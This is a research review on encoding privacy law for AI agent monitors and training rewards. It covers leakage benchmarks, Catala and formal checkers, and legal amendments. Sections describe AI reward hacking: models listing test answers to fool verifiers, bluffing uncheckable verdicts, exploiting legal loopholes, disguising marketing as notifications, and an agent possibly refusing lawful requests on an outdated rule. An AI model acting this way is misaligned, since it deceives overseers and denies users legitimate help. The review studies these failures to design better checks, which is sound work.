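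| Model | Leakage, original (%) | Leakage, prompt (%) | Leakage, trained (%) | Leakage among helpful answers, original → trained (%) | Helpfulness, original → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 52.1 → 29.6 | 1.78 → 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 52.4 → 33.9 | 1.99 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 38.9 → 29.4 | 1.05 → 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9 | 42.8 | 33.9 | 51.2 → 34.4 | 2.37 → 2.30 |

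Three of the four models leaked much less after training and stayed about as helpful. Llama's overall leakage rate hardly changed. It had leaked little before training, apparently because it was so unhelpful, but leakage did fall among its helpful answers. Mistral leaked slightly less with the prompt alone than it did after training, but with the prompt alone its helpfulness dropped to 1.17.

These gains are substantial for 590 artificial examples, and the test tasks look quite different from the training data. Still, two of the trained models leaked in about a third of their tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model from early 2025, leaked in 23.1% of its tasks with the prompt and no extra training.

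The designer can also shift the balance between usefulness and discretion by changing the keyword weights. When Lan counted restricted keywords at a quarter of their normal weight, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 38.5% of tasks and scored 2.12 for helpfulness. Counting required keywords at a quarter instead reduced leakage to 32.3% and helpfulness to 2.01.

### From judging cases to acting lawfully

When a model is asked to judge a case, someone has already picked out the relevant facts. An agent in the middle of a task has a request, a folder of documents and a tool for sending email, and nothing tells it that a legal question has come up. It has to notice the question, work out the answer, and then write a message that respects it. The *Context Reasoner* reward covers only the second step, so a model that correctly judges a leak unlawful gets a reward of 1 even if it would have leaked the data itself.

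Several studies have found that models can judge privacy questions well and still leak private information. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict from a model's internal activations whether sharing something was appropriate. Yet one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 test scenarios. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which includes images, Qwen3-VL-30B scored well when asked about the privacy norm but leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have withheld them, and GPT-5 did so in 56.9%. *Privacy in Action* (2025) describes the same gap between judgment and behavior in earlier privacy benchmarks and in research on factual questions and ethics.

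Agents do leak less when they have to judge each flow of information as part of the task. *Privacy in Action* introduced PrivacyChecker, which adds instructions for the model to list each flow and decide whether to allow it before writing anything. According to Microsoft, this reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.06% to 8.32% without any training. So GPT-4o could already judge most of these flows correctly but often failed to do so unprompted. The effect was smaller when OpenAI's o3 worked with live tools, a harder setting. PrivacyChecker reduced its leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

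Some evidence from one small model suggests that training a model's conduct also improves its judgement. Lan tested the trained Qwen2.5-7B on ConfAIde, another privacy benchmark. On two of three sets of questions about how sensitive or expected a disclosure is, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.58 to 0.67 and from 0.51 to 0.69. On the third it stayed at 0.48. The model's conduct also improved when it wrote summaries of meetings. The share that revealed a secret fell from 80% to 30%, although the share that left out necessary information rose from 10% to 15%.

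Hu and colleagues did not test the opposite direction, whether training on verdicts improves conduct. They tested their model on legal cases, exam questions, truthfulness and common sense, but never asked it to write a message using a file of personal data. Running it on PrivacyLens before and after the legal training would be a simple way to check. Their results show that the model got better at classifying descriptions of cases, but their claim that the method protects privacy goes beyond that evidence.

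*PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises earlier training for relying on artificial lists of items with no basis in human judgement, and trains agents on people's assessments of what is private. These assessments are a better source of norms than GPT-4, though people's expectations can also differ from the law.

A model trained on verdicts could be more useful as a monitor for another agent, because a monitor only has to judge. Somebody would still have to turn the agent's log into a description like those in the training data. The mix of cases would also be very different, since most of what an office assistant sends is presumably lawful, while the GDPR training cases included more than three prohibited ones for every permitted one. The *Context Reasoner* model got about 8% of the GDPR test cases wrong. At the same error rate on lawful messages, it would wrongly stop about 800 in every 10,000. The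 actual rate could be higher because the model was trained on so many violations.

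## A proposal to use a formal checker as the reward

The *Context Reasoner* reward compares a verdict with a stored answer, so someone must supply an answer for every case. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose computing the reward from a formal version of the law instead. A language model would translate a statute into a formal language, a small program would check the translation, and the result would be the model's training reward. They took the idea from mathematics, where language models write proofs and a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step.

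The model would write its drafts in `λ_law`, which adds obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date arithmetic to Catala, an existing programming language for statutes. The checker, which Heydari and Leowald call the kernel, would then test each draft. The model would explain the result in prose only after the check, so a mistake in the explanation could not change the result.

Heydari and Leowald have not benchmarked the system. Their worked examples cover German legal deadlines, the US Congress's power to regulate commerce, and international sanctions, but not privacy. They cite a study in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law had valid syntax, but code with valid syntax can still contain the wrong rule.

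### A base case and its exceptions

Legislators usually put a general rule first and its exceptions later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala to follow this order. The programmer writes a base case, attaches exceptions to it, and places each piece of code under the paragraph it translates, so a lawyer can compare the two. They intended Catala for laws that need little judgement, such as tax and benefits law. While encoding French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software. France's public finance administration has since used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

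The age of consent in Article 8 of the GDPR, for which DAPRECO's rules gave one country two ages at once, fits this pattern. Suppose country A has lowered the age to 14 and country B to 13. In simplified notation:

```
age_of_consent =
  exception:  online ∧ child_lives_in_A    → 14
  exception:  online ∧ company_based_in_B  → 13
  base case:  online                       → 16
```

Here `online` means that a company offers an online service directly to a child. Catala looks at the exceptions first and uses the base case only if none applies:

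| Situation | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online game, no link to A or B | None | 16 |
| Online game, child lives in A | One | 14 |
| Online game, child lives in A, company based in B | Two | Conflict error |
| Paper form at a sports club | None, and the base case does not apply either | Empty error |

The conflict reflects a real legal question, because Article 8 does not specify which country's age applies. The empty result means that this clause does not cover the case, though other rules on consent may.

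Neither signal is fully reliable. If both countries had chosen 13, Catala would still report a conflict, because it counts the exceptions that apply without checking whether they agree. It can also miss gaps, because its yes-or-no conditions start as false. If `may_disclose` is such a condition, the answer is "no" in any case the programmer forgot, which matches HIPAA's default but not GLBA's.

### Proving a property for every input

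The kernel first checks types, which rules out mistakes such as comparing an age with a date. It also looks for conflicts and gaps, and would find both in the age rule above. Then it uses a solver such as Z3 to check properties the program should have.

Suppose a lawyer requires that the age of consent is never below 13. Nobody could test every possible child and company, so the solver takes the program and the opposite claim, `age_of_consent < 13`, and searches for inputs that satisfy both. The program can only return 13, 14 or 16, so no such inputs exist and the requirement holds in every case. If the programmer had typed 12 for country B, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as a child outside A who uses a game from a company in B.

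The proof would also succeed if the programmer had typed 15 for country A instead of 14, because "never below 13" would still be true. Heydari and Leowald's deadline example has the same weakness. The two properties they list are that the deadline never falls before the event that triggers it, and never before the date calculated without adjusting for weekends and holidays. A program that set every deadline a week late would satisfy both. They add that the kernel verifies the calculations, but it would need a separate statement of the correct calculation to do so.

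### What a wrong draft would score

In the simplest version of the reward, a draft with type errors gets nothing. A draft with correct types that fails an asserted property gets partial credit, and one with correct types that passes the test suite gets full marks. The tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples. Heydari and Leowald also suggest a finer scale, with weights that they offer only as an illustration:

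| Check | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct types | 0.1 |
| Static analysis, for example for conflicts and gaps | 0.2 |
| Test assertions | 0.4 |
| Properties proved by the solver | 0.2 |
| Same structure of rules and exceptions as the statute | 0.1 |

Suppose a draft of the GDPR's consent rule ignores withdrawal, as the printed C-Trace formula does. Of 20 equally weighted tests, one involves a person who has withdrawn consent. The draft fails that test and passes everything else:

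```
0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 19/20 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.98
```

The effect of the missing 0.02 depends on the other drafts. Heydari and Leowald would train with GRPO, as Lan did. GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of drafts from each draft's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight drafts handles withdrawal and scores 1.00 while the other seven score 0.98, the correct draft gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training strongly favours the correct one. But if all eight ignore withdrawal, and one has another fault and scores 0.80, the other seven get +0.38 each, so training makes the wrong rule more likely. If none of the 20 tests involves a withdrawal, correct and incorrect drafts both score 1.00, and the reward cannot distinguish them.

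Heydari and Leowald also want the kernel's pass-or-fail verdict to determine whether the reward is positive or negative, with the finer scores changing only its size. They don't specify whether failing one test would make the overall verdict a fail. If it did, the draft without withdrawal would get a negative reward, but only because somebody had thought to test for withdrawal.

### Can a model game the checker?

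Heydari and Leowald argue that training against a sound, deterministic checker can reward only outputs that the checker can certify. They conclude that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense".

The proposal reasonably assumes that the checker is sound. For the kinds of arithmetic it describes, Z3 reports that no counterexample exists only when there is none, so a model cannot get a false property accepted unless the software has a bug. This is an advantage over using another language model as the judge, since a persuasive but wrong answer may mislead that model.

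The reward as a whole is less clearly deterministic. The kernel checks only the program, but the proposed training also scores each draft by translating it back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the statute. That step presumably needs a language model, and a draft could score well because of that model's mistakes. Partial credit also weakens the premise that uncertified drafts receive no reward, unless the negative sign overrides that credit.

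The conclusion would not follow even if every premise held. The kernel certifies what follows from the program, but the program can contain the wrong rule, which is the specification gap. In mathematics, a person can fix the theorem and leave only the proof to the model, whereas in this proposal the model writes the rule itself. It can therefore earn a high reward for a wrong rule if no test or property covers the rule's faults. How easily a model can game the reward depends on who writes those tests and properties. If the model wrote them too, it could choose ones that its draft was sure to pass.

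In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models in a setting closer to mathematics, using logic puzzles whose premises are already written in formal notation. For each step of a proof, the model names the premises it uses, the rule of inference and the conclusion. A solver then searches for a situation in which those premises are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, later steps may build on the conclusion. The training improved the accuracy of four models on three benchmarks. The model cannot raise its reward by changing the premises, because the puzzle fixes them. A privacy version would need experts to formalize the statute and the facts first, but Heydari and Leowald want the model to formalize the statute.

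Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the kernel will "faithfully verify a wrong conclusion" if the program contains the wrong rule. They reply that probabilistic systems have the same problem and also hallucinate, miscalculate and reason in ways nobody can inspect. This is a fair argument for writing rules down, since a lawyer can read a wrong rule and correct it once for all cases. But it doesn't support the claim about gaming. Training favours drafts that score well, including those with mistakes the tests miss, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those the tests are worst at finding. Formalization can also add errors. Heydari and Leowald cite a study of contract coverage in which unguided formalization sometimes did worse than a language model alone.

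They suggest several ways to narrow the gap, including placing the code beside the statute and generating hundreds of thousands of test inputs automatically. Generated inputs can reveal conflicts and crashes, but somebody still has to supply the legally correct answers. Vernie and Grabmair's method could show which answers are most worth getting. For each provision, a language model writes short scenarios based on as many as 25 of the disagreements between drafts. A lawyer's answers to these scenarios would make good tests.

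Official software can also supply answers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that a Catala program matched the official French family-benefits simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another system for encoding law. No comparable official calculator exists for deciding whether a hospital may disclose a record.

### Training against imperfect checkers

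A draft can also pass a test suite by listing the answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explained why some trains went east, such as "it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right answer for the trains shown. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. GPT-5-mini did this 84 times at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest.

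Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a model with different checkers. The shortcut became more common during training with the original checker, but stayed near zero with one that renamed the trains before applying the rule. A legal draft could take a similar shortcut by including each test case as its own exception. Under the illustrative weights, it could score 0.9, losing only the points for matching the statute's structure. Changing the names in the tests would catch the simplest versions of this shortcut.

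A model can also produce a correct program that is of little use to an auditor. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small model to solve arithmetic problems in Prolog. When the reward mainly checked the answer, format and surface syntax, the model often reasoned in prose and used Prolog only for the final calculation. Also rewarding the program's structure raised the share of properly structured programs from 50% to 95% with one prompt, but the more structured programs were less accurate overall.

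Some faults in a checker do little harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why access policies allowed or blocked an AI agent's actions. Each policy used ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, so the researchers could compute exactly which features had determined each decision. They trained the model with different checkers and measured the true quality of its explanations on a scale where 1 is perfect:

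| Checker used in training | True quality after training (two runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Missing one rule of the policy | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Accepts any set of features that is enough to justify the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |

The model started at 0.73, so the third checker made it worse. That checker did not penalise irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite about eight when three were enough. Meanwhile, the score the checker gave the model rose to 0.94. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the damage was smaller but usually still measurable.

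More surprisingly, training with a rule missing did no measurable harm, even though removing the most influential rule from one policy changed about 10% of its decisions. This was because the checker still ranked most explanations correctly. But the model only had to explain decisions. A model that makes decisions and is rewarded for agreeing with an incomplete privacy rule would probably learn the wrong verdict in cases where the missing part matters.

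### Paying for a verdict nobody can check

A privacy checker can often confirm a violation if the model identifies the event and the clause it breaks. It may be unable to confirm "no violation", because the log is incomplete or a predicate needs human judgement. A designer might still give some reward for a "no violation" answer, so that the model doesn't call everything a violation.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when such rewards teach a model to bluff, meaning to give the uncheckable verdict when it is wrong. In their main experiment, a model had to determine whether a statement followed from a set of Datalog rules. It received a reward of `r` for showing correctly that the statement did not follow, and `b` for claiming without proof that it did. If an attempt to show that the statement does not follow succeeds with probability `p`, its average reward is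 `p × r`. Bluffing is rewarded more when `b` is larger than that. One of their models succeeded in 77% of its attempts, so `r` had to be at least 1.3 times `b` (1 ÷ 0.77) for bluffing not to have the higher average reward.

This simple threshold predicted the results well. Across seven sets of experiments, which also covered Python code and school mathematics, no model trained above the threshold ended up bluffing almost all the time. Some models trained slightly below it recovered because their success rate improved before bluffing became dominant.

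Raising the reward for finding a bug much further caused the opposite problem. In the Python task, the model received `r` for an input that exposed a bug and `b` for calling the program correct. When `p × r` was three times `b`, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. A privacy monitor trained with a similar reward might flag half of all lawful messages.

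In the Datalog task, rewarding only valid proofs, whichever answer they supported, avoided bluffing. Models trained this way recognised 90% to 99.5% of the statements that did not follow. The models were small, and every answer in the task had a proof. In privacy law, such a reward scheme would give no reward for cases that depend on an undefined predicate, so the model would learn only from the cases a program can decide.

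### Loopholes in the law itself

Even a perfect encoding of the law preserves its loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules with loopholes that the authorities later closed. They removed the corrections and rewarded a model for good outcomes under the old rules, such as a cheap ticket for an airline passenger. The model rediscovered 61% of the documented loopholes without being told to look for them. When the researchers closed a loophole during training, later strategies often followed the new wording but used the same trick. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on how many loopholes the model found.

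Training accounts for only some of these discoveries. Without this training, the model still found 54% of the loopholes when the researchers sampled the same number of answers, perhaps because it had already read about these well-known loopholes. Another language model simulated the consequences of each strategy, so the study doesn't show that the strategies would work in practice.

An agent trained this way could learn to use the GLBA loophole that let Bob's balance reach a data broker through two other companies. If the agent were rewarded for delivering data to the broker and penalised only for breaking the formula, training would favour that indirect route.

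The same kind of search could help people find a rule's loopholes before using it as a reward. In Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, a language model found a US tax strategy that appears to be new. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes finding loopholes by searching formalized tax rules, but calls language models too unreliable to write those rules.

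### From drafting rules to rewarding conduct

Heydari and Leowald's reward scores a translation of the law, not an agent's actions. A designer could train an agent on an approved program's verdicts, but the program would need facts about each action. Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments suggest how sensitive training can be to errors in those facts. When their checker was wrong 5% of the time about whether each feature was present in an explanation, training still worked fairly well. At 15%, the model ended up worse than before training. With ten features, a 15% error rate means at least one mistake in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Those errors were random, but an agent in training could learn which wording produces errors in its favour.

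The reward would also need to penalise withholding too much, because an agent that sends nothing breaks few disclosure rules. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. That reward did not depend on giving an answer, and the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. This may be partly because long responses reached the length limit before giving an answer.

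Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point for a useful message and 0 for silence, and subtracts a penalty when the checker flags a message. In the C-Trace tests, a 10% labelling error rate led to false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. If 16% of lawful messages were also flagged, a penalty of 5 would reduce the average reward for sending one to 0.2 (1 − 0.16 × 5). A penalty of 10 would reduce it to −0.6, so the agent would do better to stay silent. But with a penalty of 5, an unlawful message still earns a positive reward on average if the checker catches it less than 20% of the time. Changing the penalty alone cannot solve both problems, so the designer needs a more accurate checker.

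An agent could also get around rules about purpose, even if the checker, like C-Trace, takes the purpose from the tool instead of the agent's own label. In the Shopper example, `notify_customer` needs no consent but `send_marketing_email` does, so an agent rewarded for sales could put an advertisement in a support notification. A second model could compare each message with its stated purpose, but then training would also reward any wording that misled that model.

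## How much of the law is covered, and what happens when it changes

A monitor or a reward can enforce only the rules that somebody has encoded. The systems described so far differ greatly in how much law they contain and how far anyone has tested them:

| System | Law and portion encoded | Formal language | Who supplies the facts | Output | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLFP with `reduce` | Disclosure clauses of HIPAA and GLBA | First-order temporal logic | Logs and databases, with people for purposes and beliefs | A verdict, or the questions still open | Simulated logs |
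| DAPRECO | GDPR duties of controllers and processors | Reified input/output logic | Whoever describes the company's practices | Obligations, permissions and legal classifications | Nothing in 2020, when no program could run it |
| Arfelt's log monitor | GDPR duties that a log can show | Metric first-order temporal logic | A hand-made translation of log entries | The moments at which a violation occurred | One foundation's log |
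| C-Trace | Four GDPR principles | First-order formulas over a trace | A category extractor and the deployer's policy | Allow, edit or block | 2,000 dialogues with four test agents |
| Nguyen's drafting agents | Selected GDPR articles | Pythen | A language model, from a story it wrote | True or false | 120 samples that people reviewed |
| Context Reasoner | HIPAA, GDPR and AI Act, through labelled cases | None | Whoever wrote the case description | Prohibited, permitted or not related | 1,271 benchmark cases |
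| Heydari and Leowald's kernel | No privacy law yet | `λ_law`, based on Catala | Whoever writes the tests | Errors, proofs and a reward | No benchmark |

### Three measures of coverage

"Coverage" can mean the share of a law's clauses that someone has encoded as rules, the share that a program can decide without human judgement, or the share of real cases that the program decides correctly. Suppose a hospital encodes 50 of a law's 100 clauses, and a program can decide ten of those without human judgement. If 95% of the hospital's messages fall under those ten clauses, and errors in the facts make one in ten of the program's verdicts wrong, the program decides about 86% of messages correctly (0.95 × 0.9). Coverage is then 50%, 10% or about 86%, depending on the measure.

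How much of a law an encoding covers depends on which clauses are counted. Chong and colleagues call PrivacyLFP's encoding complete because they count only clauses on disclosure, whereas *Formalizing Privacy Laws for License Generation and Data Repository Decision Automation* (2019) describes the same work as covering portions of the two laws.

A principle can also be only partly encoded. C-Trace's consent formula recognises two of the GDPR's six grounds for processing, consent and legitimate interests. But FinAssist, the bank agent in its tests, checks customers' identity because the law requires it, which is a third ground. The printed formula has no exemption for that, so the bank would presumably have to list identity checks as a legitimate interest. The verdict would be right, but the wrong label could cause trouble later, because people have a right to object to processing based on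 legitimate interests but not to processing the law requires.

On the second measure, a program could fully decide only about a fifth of PrivacyLFP's HIPAA clauses, even if hospitals standardized their forms. MonPoly can check nine of Arfelt's eleven formulas, but Arfelt's team had already left out the articles that require interpretation. C-Trace can decide all four of its formulas only because the deployer has already judged which data are necessary.

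The third measure requires cases with reliable answers from someone other than the system's designers. *Context Reasoner* comes closest. It correctly answered about 38 of 43 HIPAA test cases from American courts, although it has no encoded clauses. Arfelt's team used a real log but had no independent list of violations to check whether the monitor had missed any.

The language model that checked C-Trace's test results flagged only 4% of harmless dialogues, but its verdicts on consent often differed from the test program's. Kahani and colleagues attribute these differences to genuine uncertainty about when a company needs consent to use a support channel for another purpose. If so, testing more dialogues of the same kind would not show which verdicts are right.

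### Duties that the encodings leave out

C-Trace omits impact assessments, breach notification and records of processing because its monitor checks only what happens in an agent's session. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before a company starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A hospital could therefore break the law by switching on an agent without one, even if everything the agent did afterwards passed the monitor's checks. A program could check that an assessment exists and predates the launch, but a person would have to judge whether it was adequate. The same is true of security programmes. Breach notification is easier to formalize because it has a deadline, but the program must be told when the company learned of the breach.

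Other duties depend on laws outside the encoding. HIPAA does not override state laws that protect health information more strictly, as *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2025, FindLaw) notes. A program that contains only HIPAA can therefore permit a disclosure that a state forbids. A 2024 amendment to HIPAA also made a hospital's permission to answer certain requests for records depend on whether the patient's reproductive care had been lawful in the state where it was provided, or protected by federal law. A full encoding would have needed every state's abortion law.

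The amendment partly avoided this by requiring the hospital to presume that care given by another provider was lawful, unless it knew otherwise or received substantial evidence to the contrary. This presumption is easy to write as a default with two exceptions. But a hospital that received a request about its own care still had to work out whether the care was lawful.

The GDPR also leaves some choices to EU member states. They may set the age of consent for online services, add conditions on the use of genetic, biometric and health data, and make their own rules for employees' data. An encoding therefore needs the country as an input, and a rule for deciding which country's law applies when a company has customers abroad.

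Finally, disclosures that are each lawful can still cause harm together. Chong and colleagues describe how two queries that each preserve privacy can reveal private information when their results are combined. Suppose a clinic tells an employer on Monday that 12 of the employer's 40 staff have had treatment for depression. Ann then leaves the company, and on Friday the clinic reports 11 of 39. If nothing else has changed, the employer can work out that Ann was one of the 12.

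A formula that tests each message separately would pass both reports. Temporal logic can refer to earlier messages, so a rule could forbid the second report, but someone would have to anticipate the harmful combination. The employer might also combine one report with information from elsewhere that the clinic's log would not contain.

### When pseudonymised data are personal

Even a well-covered law can change after somebody has encoded it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, changed how programs should treat pseudonymised data, in which codes typically replace names. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should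 receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form.

Some of the people affected complained that the SRB had not told them about this transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled that decision in 2023. The Court of Justice set aside that judgment and sent the case back for a new decision (EUR-Lex, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

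The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for every person in all cases. The data may be personal for a controller who can identify the people, but not for a recipient who can't. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, an academic note on the judgment, calls this the "relative" approach. DAPRECO's predicate `PersonalData(z, w)` names the data and the person they concern, but not who holds the data. It needs a third argument:

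```
PersonalData(comment, ann, srb)       → true, because the SRB can identify Ann
PersonalData(comment, ann, deloitte)  → true only if Deloitte can identify Ann
```

Every rule that uses the predicate must then refer to the correct holder. The Court held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell Ann about the transfer even if Deloitte could never find out who she was. A rule about Deloitte's own duties would use the second line instead.

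Fact extraction may also need to change. The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author, without any need to examine the opinion's content, purpose or effects. C-Trace's test extractor searches for text patterns, such as the format of an email address, and opinions have no such pattern.

The judgment interprets a regulation for EU institutions that is separate from the GDPR. But *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that both laws use the same definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation, so the ruling also matters for companies.

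Old verdicts on pseudonymised transfers need rechecking, because a court's interpretation generally applies to earlier events too. A program that followed the 2023 judgment may have cleared a company that told nobody about a transfer, on the grounds that the recipient could not identify anyone. That company probably broke the law. A program that treated such data as personal for everyone may have wrongly flagged recipients as breaking the law.

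### A HIPAA rule that lasted six months

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the amendment on reproductive care in April 2024, after the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion. It prohibited disclosures made to investigate or penalise anyone merely for seeking, obtaining, providing or facilitating lawful reproductive care. In PrivacyLFP, this prohibition would be a new negative norm.

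The amendment also restricted existing permissions. The Federal Register's *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024) lists a new section, §164.509, on attestations. Anyone who wanted records potentially related to reproductive care for health oversight, court proceedings, law enforcement or a coroner's work had to sign a statement that the purpose was not prohibited. An encoding would need to add this condition to four sets of permissions in §164.512.

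Carmen Purl, a doctor who owns a clinic in Texas, challenged the amendment, and on 18 June 2025 a federal court vacated most of it (Leloudis, 2025, *Final Update on the 2024 HIPAA Final Rule Regarding Reproductive Health*). The court held, among other things, that the amendment unlawfully limited state public health laws. Two cities and a group of doctors appealed, but the Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, dismissed their appeal that September.

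The maintainers of an encoding would have to delete the new prohibition and the attestation condition. They could not just restore the version from before the amendment, because the court left in place some changes to the privacy notices that hospitals give patients. HHS gave hospitals until February 2026 to make those changes. PrivacyLFP, which dates from 2010, never contained the prohibition, so on this point it became outdated when the prohibition took effect and correct again when the court removed it.

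The amendment took effect on 25 June 2024, but hospitals did not have to comply until 23 December. The day before that deadline, the court granted Dr Purl and her clinic a preliminary injunction. In March 2025, other clinics had to follow the prohibition, but a court order blocked its enforcement against hers. An encoding with only a start and an end date would give the wrong answer for her clinic.

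Removing a prohibition or an extra condition cannot make a lawful disclosure unlawful, so only "forbidden" verdicts that rested on the amendment need rechecking. If a hospital refused a request because of the amendment and the request is still open, the hospital should reconsider it under the current rules. If a hospital made a disclosure in March 2025 that the amendment forbade, a lawyer must first decide whether the court's order applies retroactively to that date.

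### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under one amendment to Article 4(1) of the GDPR, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that this would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

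On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position, which is to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments that touch the GDPR and the related rules on electronic communications. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest party group was divided.

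For now, the proposal doesn't require changing any rule or rechecking old verdicts. If the Commission's definition became law, programmers would have to revise `PersonalData` again. The Council's version would keep the current definition but could require new rules on pseudonymisation. The Council also proposes safeguards for using sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training, which would probably become new exceptions to the ban in Article 9.

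A company could encode both versions as drafts and run its past logs through each. Any differences in the results would show which of its practices depend on the version adopted. The drafts should not affect real verdicts until a law takes effect, and that law's transitional provisions would determine how to treat processing that had already begun.

### Keeping an encoding up to date

Maintainers need to record more than the formula. For the HIPAA prohibition, the record might look like this:

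```
rule:      no disclosure to investigate or penalise lawful reproductive care
source:    45 CFR 164.502, as amended on 26 April 2024
applies:   from 23 December 2024 to 18 June 2025
except:    Dr Purl's clinic, injunction of 22 December 2024
ended by:  Purl v HHS
tests:     the saved cases that depend on this rule
```

If each rule records its source, someone who learns that a court has struck down §164.509 can search for every rule based on it. DAPRECO already links its formulas to paragraphs of the GDPR. But links like these would not have been enough after the SRB judgment, because the Court changed how to read the definition of personal data without changing its text. Maintainers also need links to court decisions and a list of all the rules that use each predicate. Without that list, they could give `PersonalData` a third argument and miss formulas that still supply two, which would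 then break.

Recording each rule's effective dates lets a program judge each event by the rules that applied when it happened. Each verdict should also be stored with the version of the encoding that produced it, so that auditors can find the verdicts that relied on a faulty rule. HHS says it may modify a given HIPAA standard no more than once every 12 months, but a court can strike one down at any time.

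Rechecking also requires the original records. The shortened formula that `reduce` returns is equivalent to the old rule, so after an amendment the auditor must start again from the new rule and the full log. `précis` has a similar problem because its summaries contain only what the old rules needed. If the hospital has discarded the log, it may be unable to apply a new interpretation to past events. But keeping the full log can conflict with the GDPR, which requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

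Regression tests are saved cases with approved answers that maintainers rerun after every edit to catch unintended changes. Kahani and colleagues also keep four tests that they expect C-Trace to fail, on extraction errors such as wrong labels and changes of language, to keep these weaknesses visible. Approved answers can go out of date. A test based on the 2023 SRB judgment would wrongly fail a program that correctly followed the 2025 one. Each test therefore needs its own source and dates, and a lawyer has to approve any new answer.

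A model trained on verdicts has no separate rule to delete. To remove the HIPAA prohibition from a model like *Context Reasoner*, its developers would have to find the training cases whose labels depended on it, correct those labels and retrain the model. If they had used those verdicts to train an agent, the agent might keep refusing lawful requests until they retrained it too.

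## How the encodings deal with vague legal terms

Maintainers can update an encoding only if somebody can write down what the law requires, and nobody can do this completely for some central terms of privacy law. HIPAA requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to disclose no more than the "minimum necessary". The GDPR allows a company to use a person's data without consent where this is "necessary" for its "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests override them.

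### Open texture, ambiguity, missing facts and balancing

Hart's standard example of open texture is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. As Heydari and Leowald recount, the rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the uncertain ones its penumbra, where a judge has to use discretion.

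The term "minimum necessary" is vague in the same way. Suppose an insurer has to decide whether to pay for treating a broken wrist. The hospital clearly may send the X-ray report and clearly may not send notes from the patient's psychiatrist, but a record of an earlier fracture in the same wrist is a borderline case. Legislators often intend this vagueness. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), they use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to let courts decide case by case.

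Other kinds of doubt look similar but need different remedies. Suppose Ann has shopped at an online store for six years. One night somebody logs in to her account and orders a €900 phone to a new address. The store's AI agent wants to read her purchase history to judge whether the order is really hers. Ann has not consented to this, so the store relies on its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR:

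```
may_use(purchase_history, ann, fraud_prevention) if
    legitimate_interest(fraud_prevention)
  ∧ necessary(purchase_history, fraud_prevention)
  ∧ ¬overridden(fraud_prevention, ann)
```

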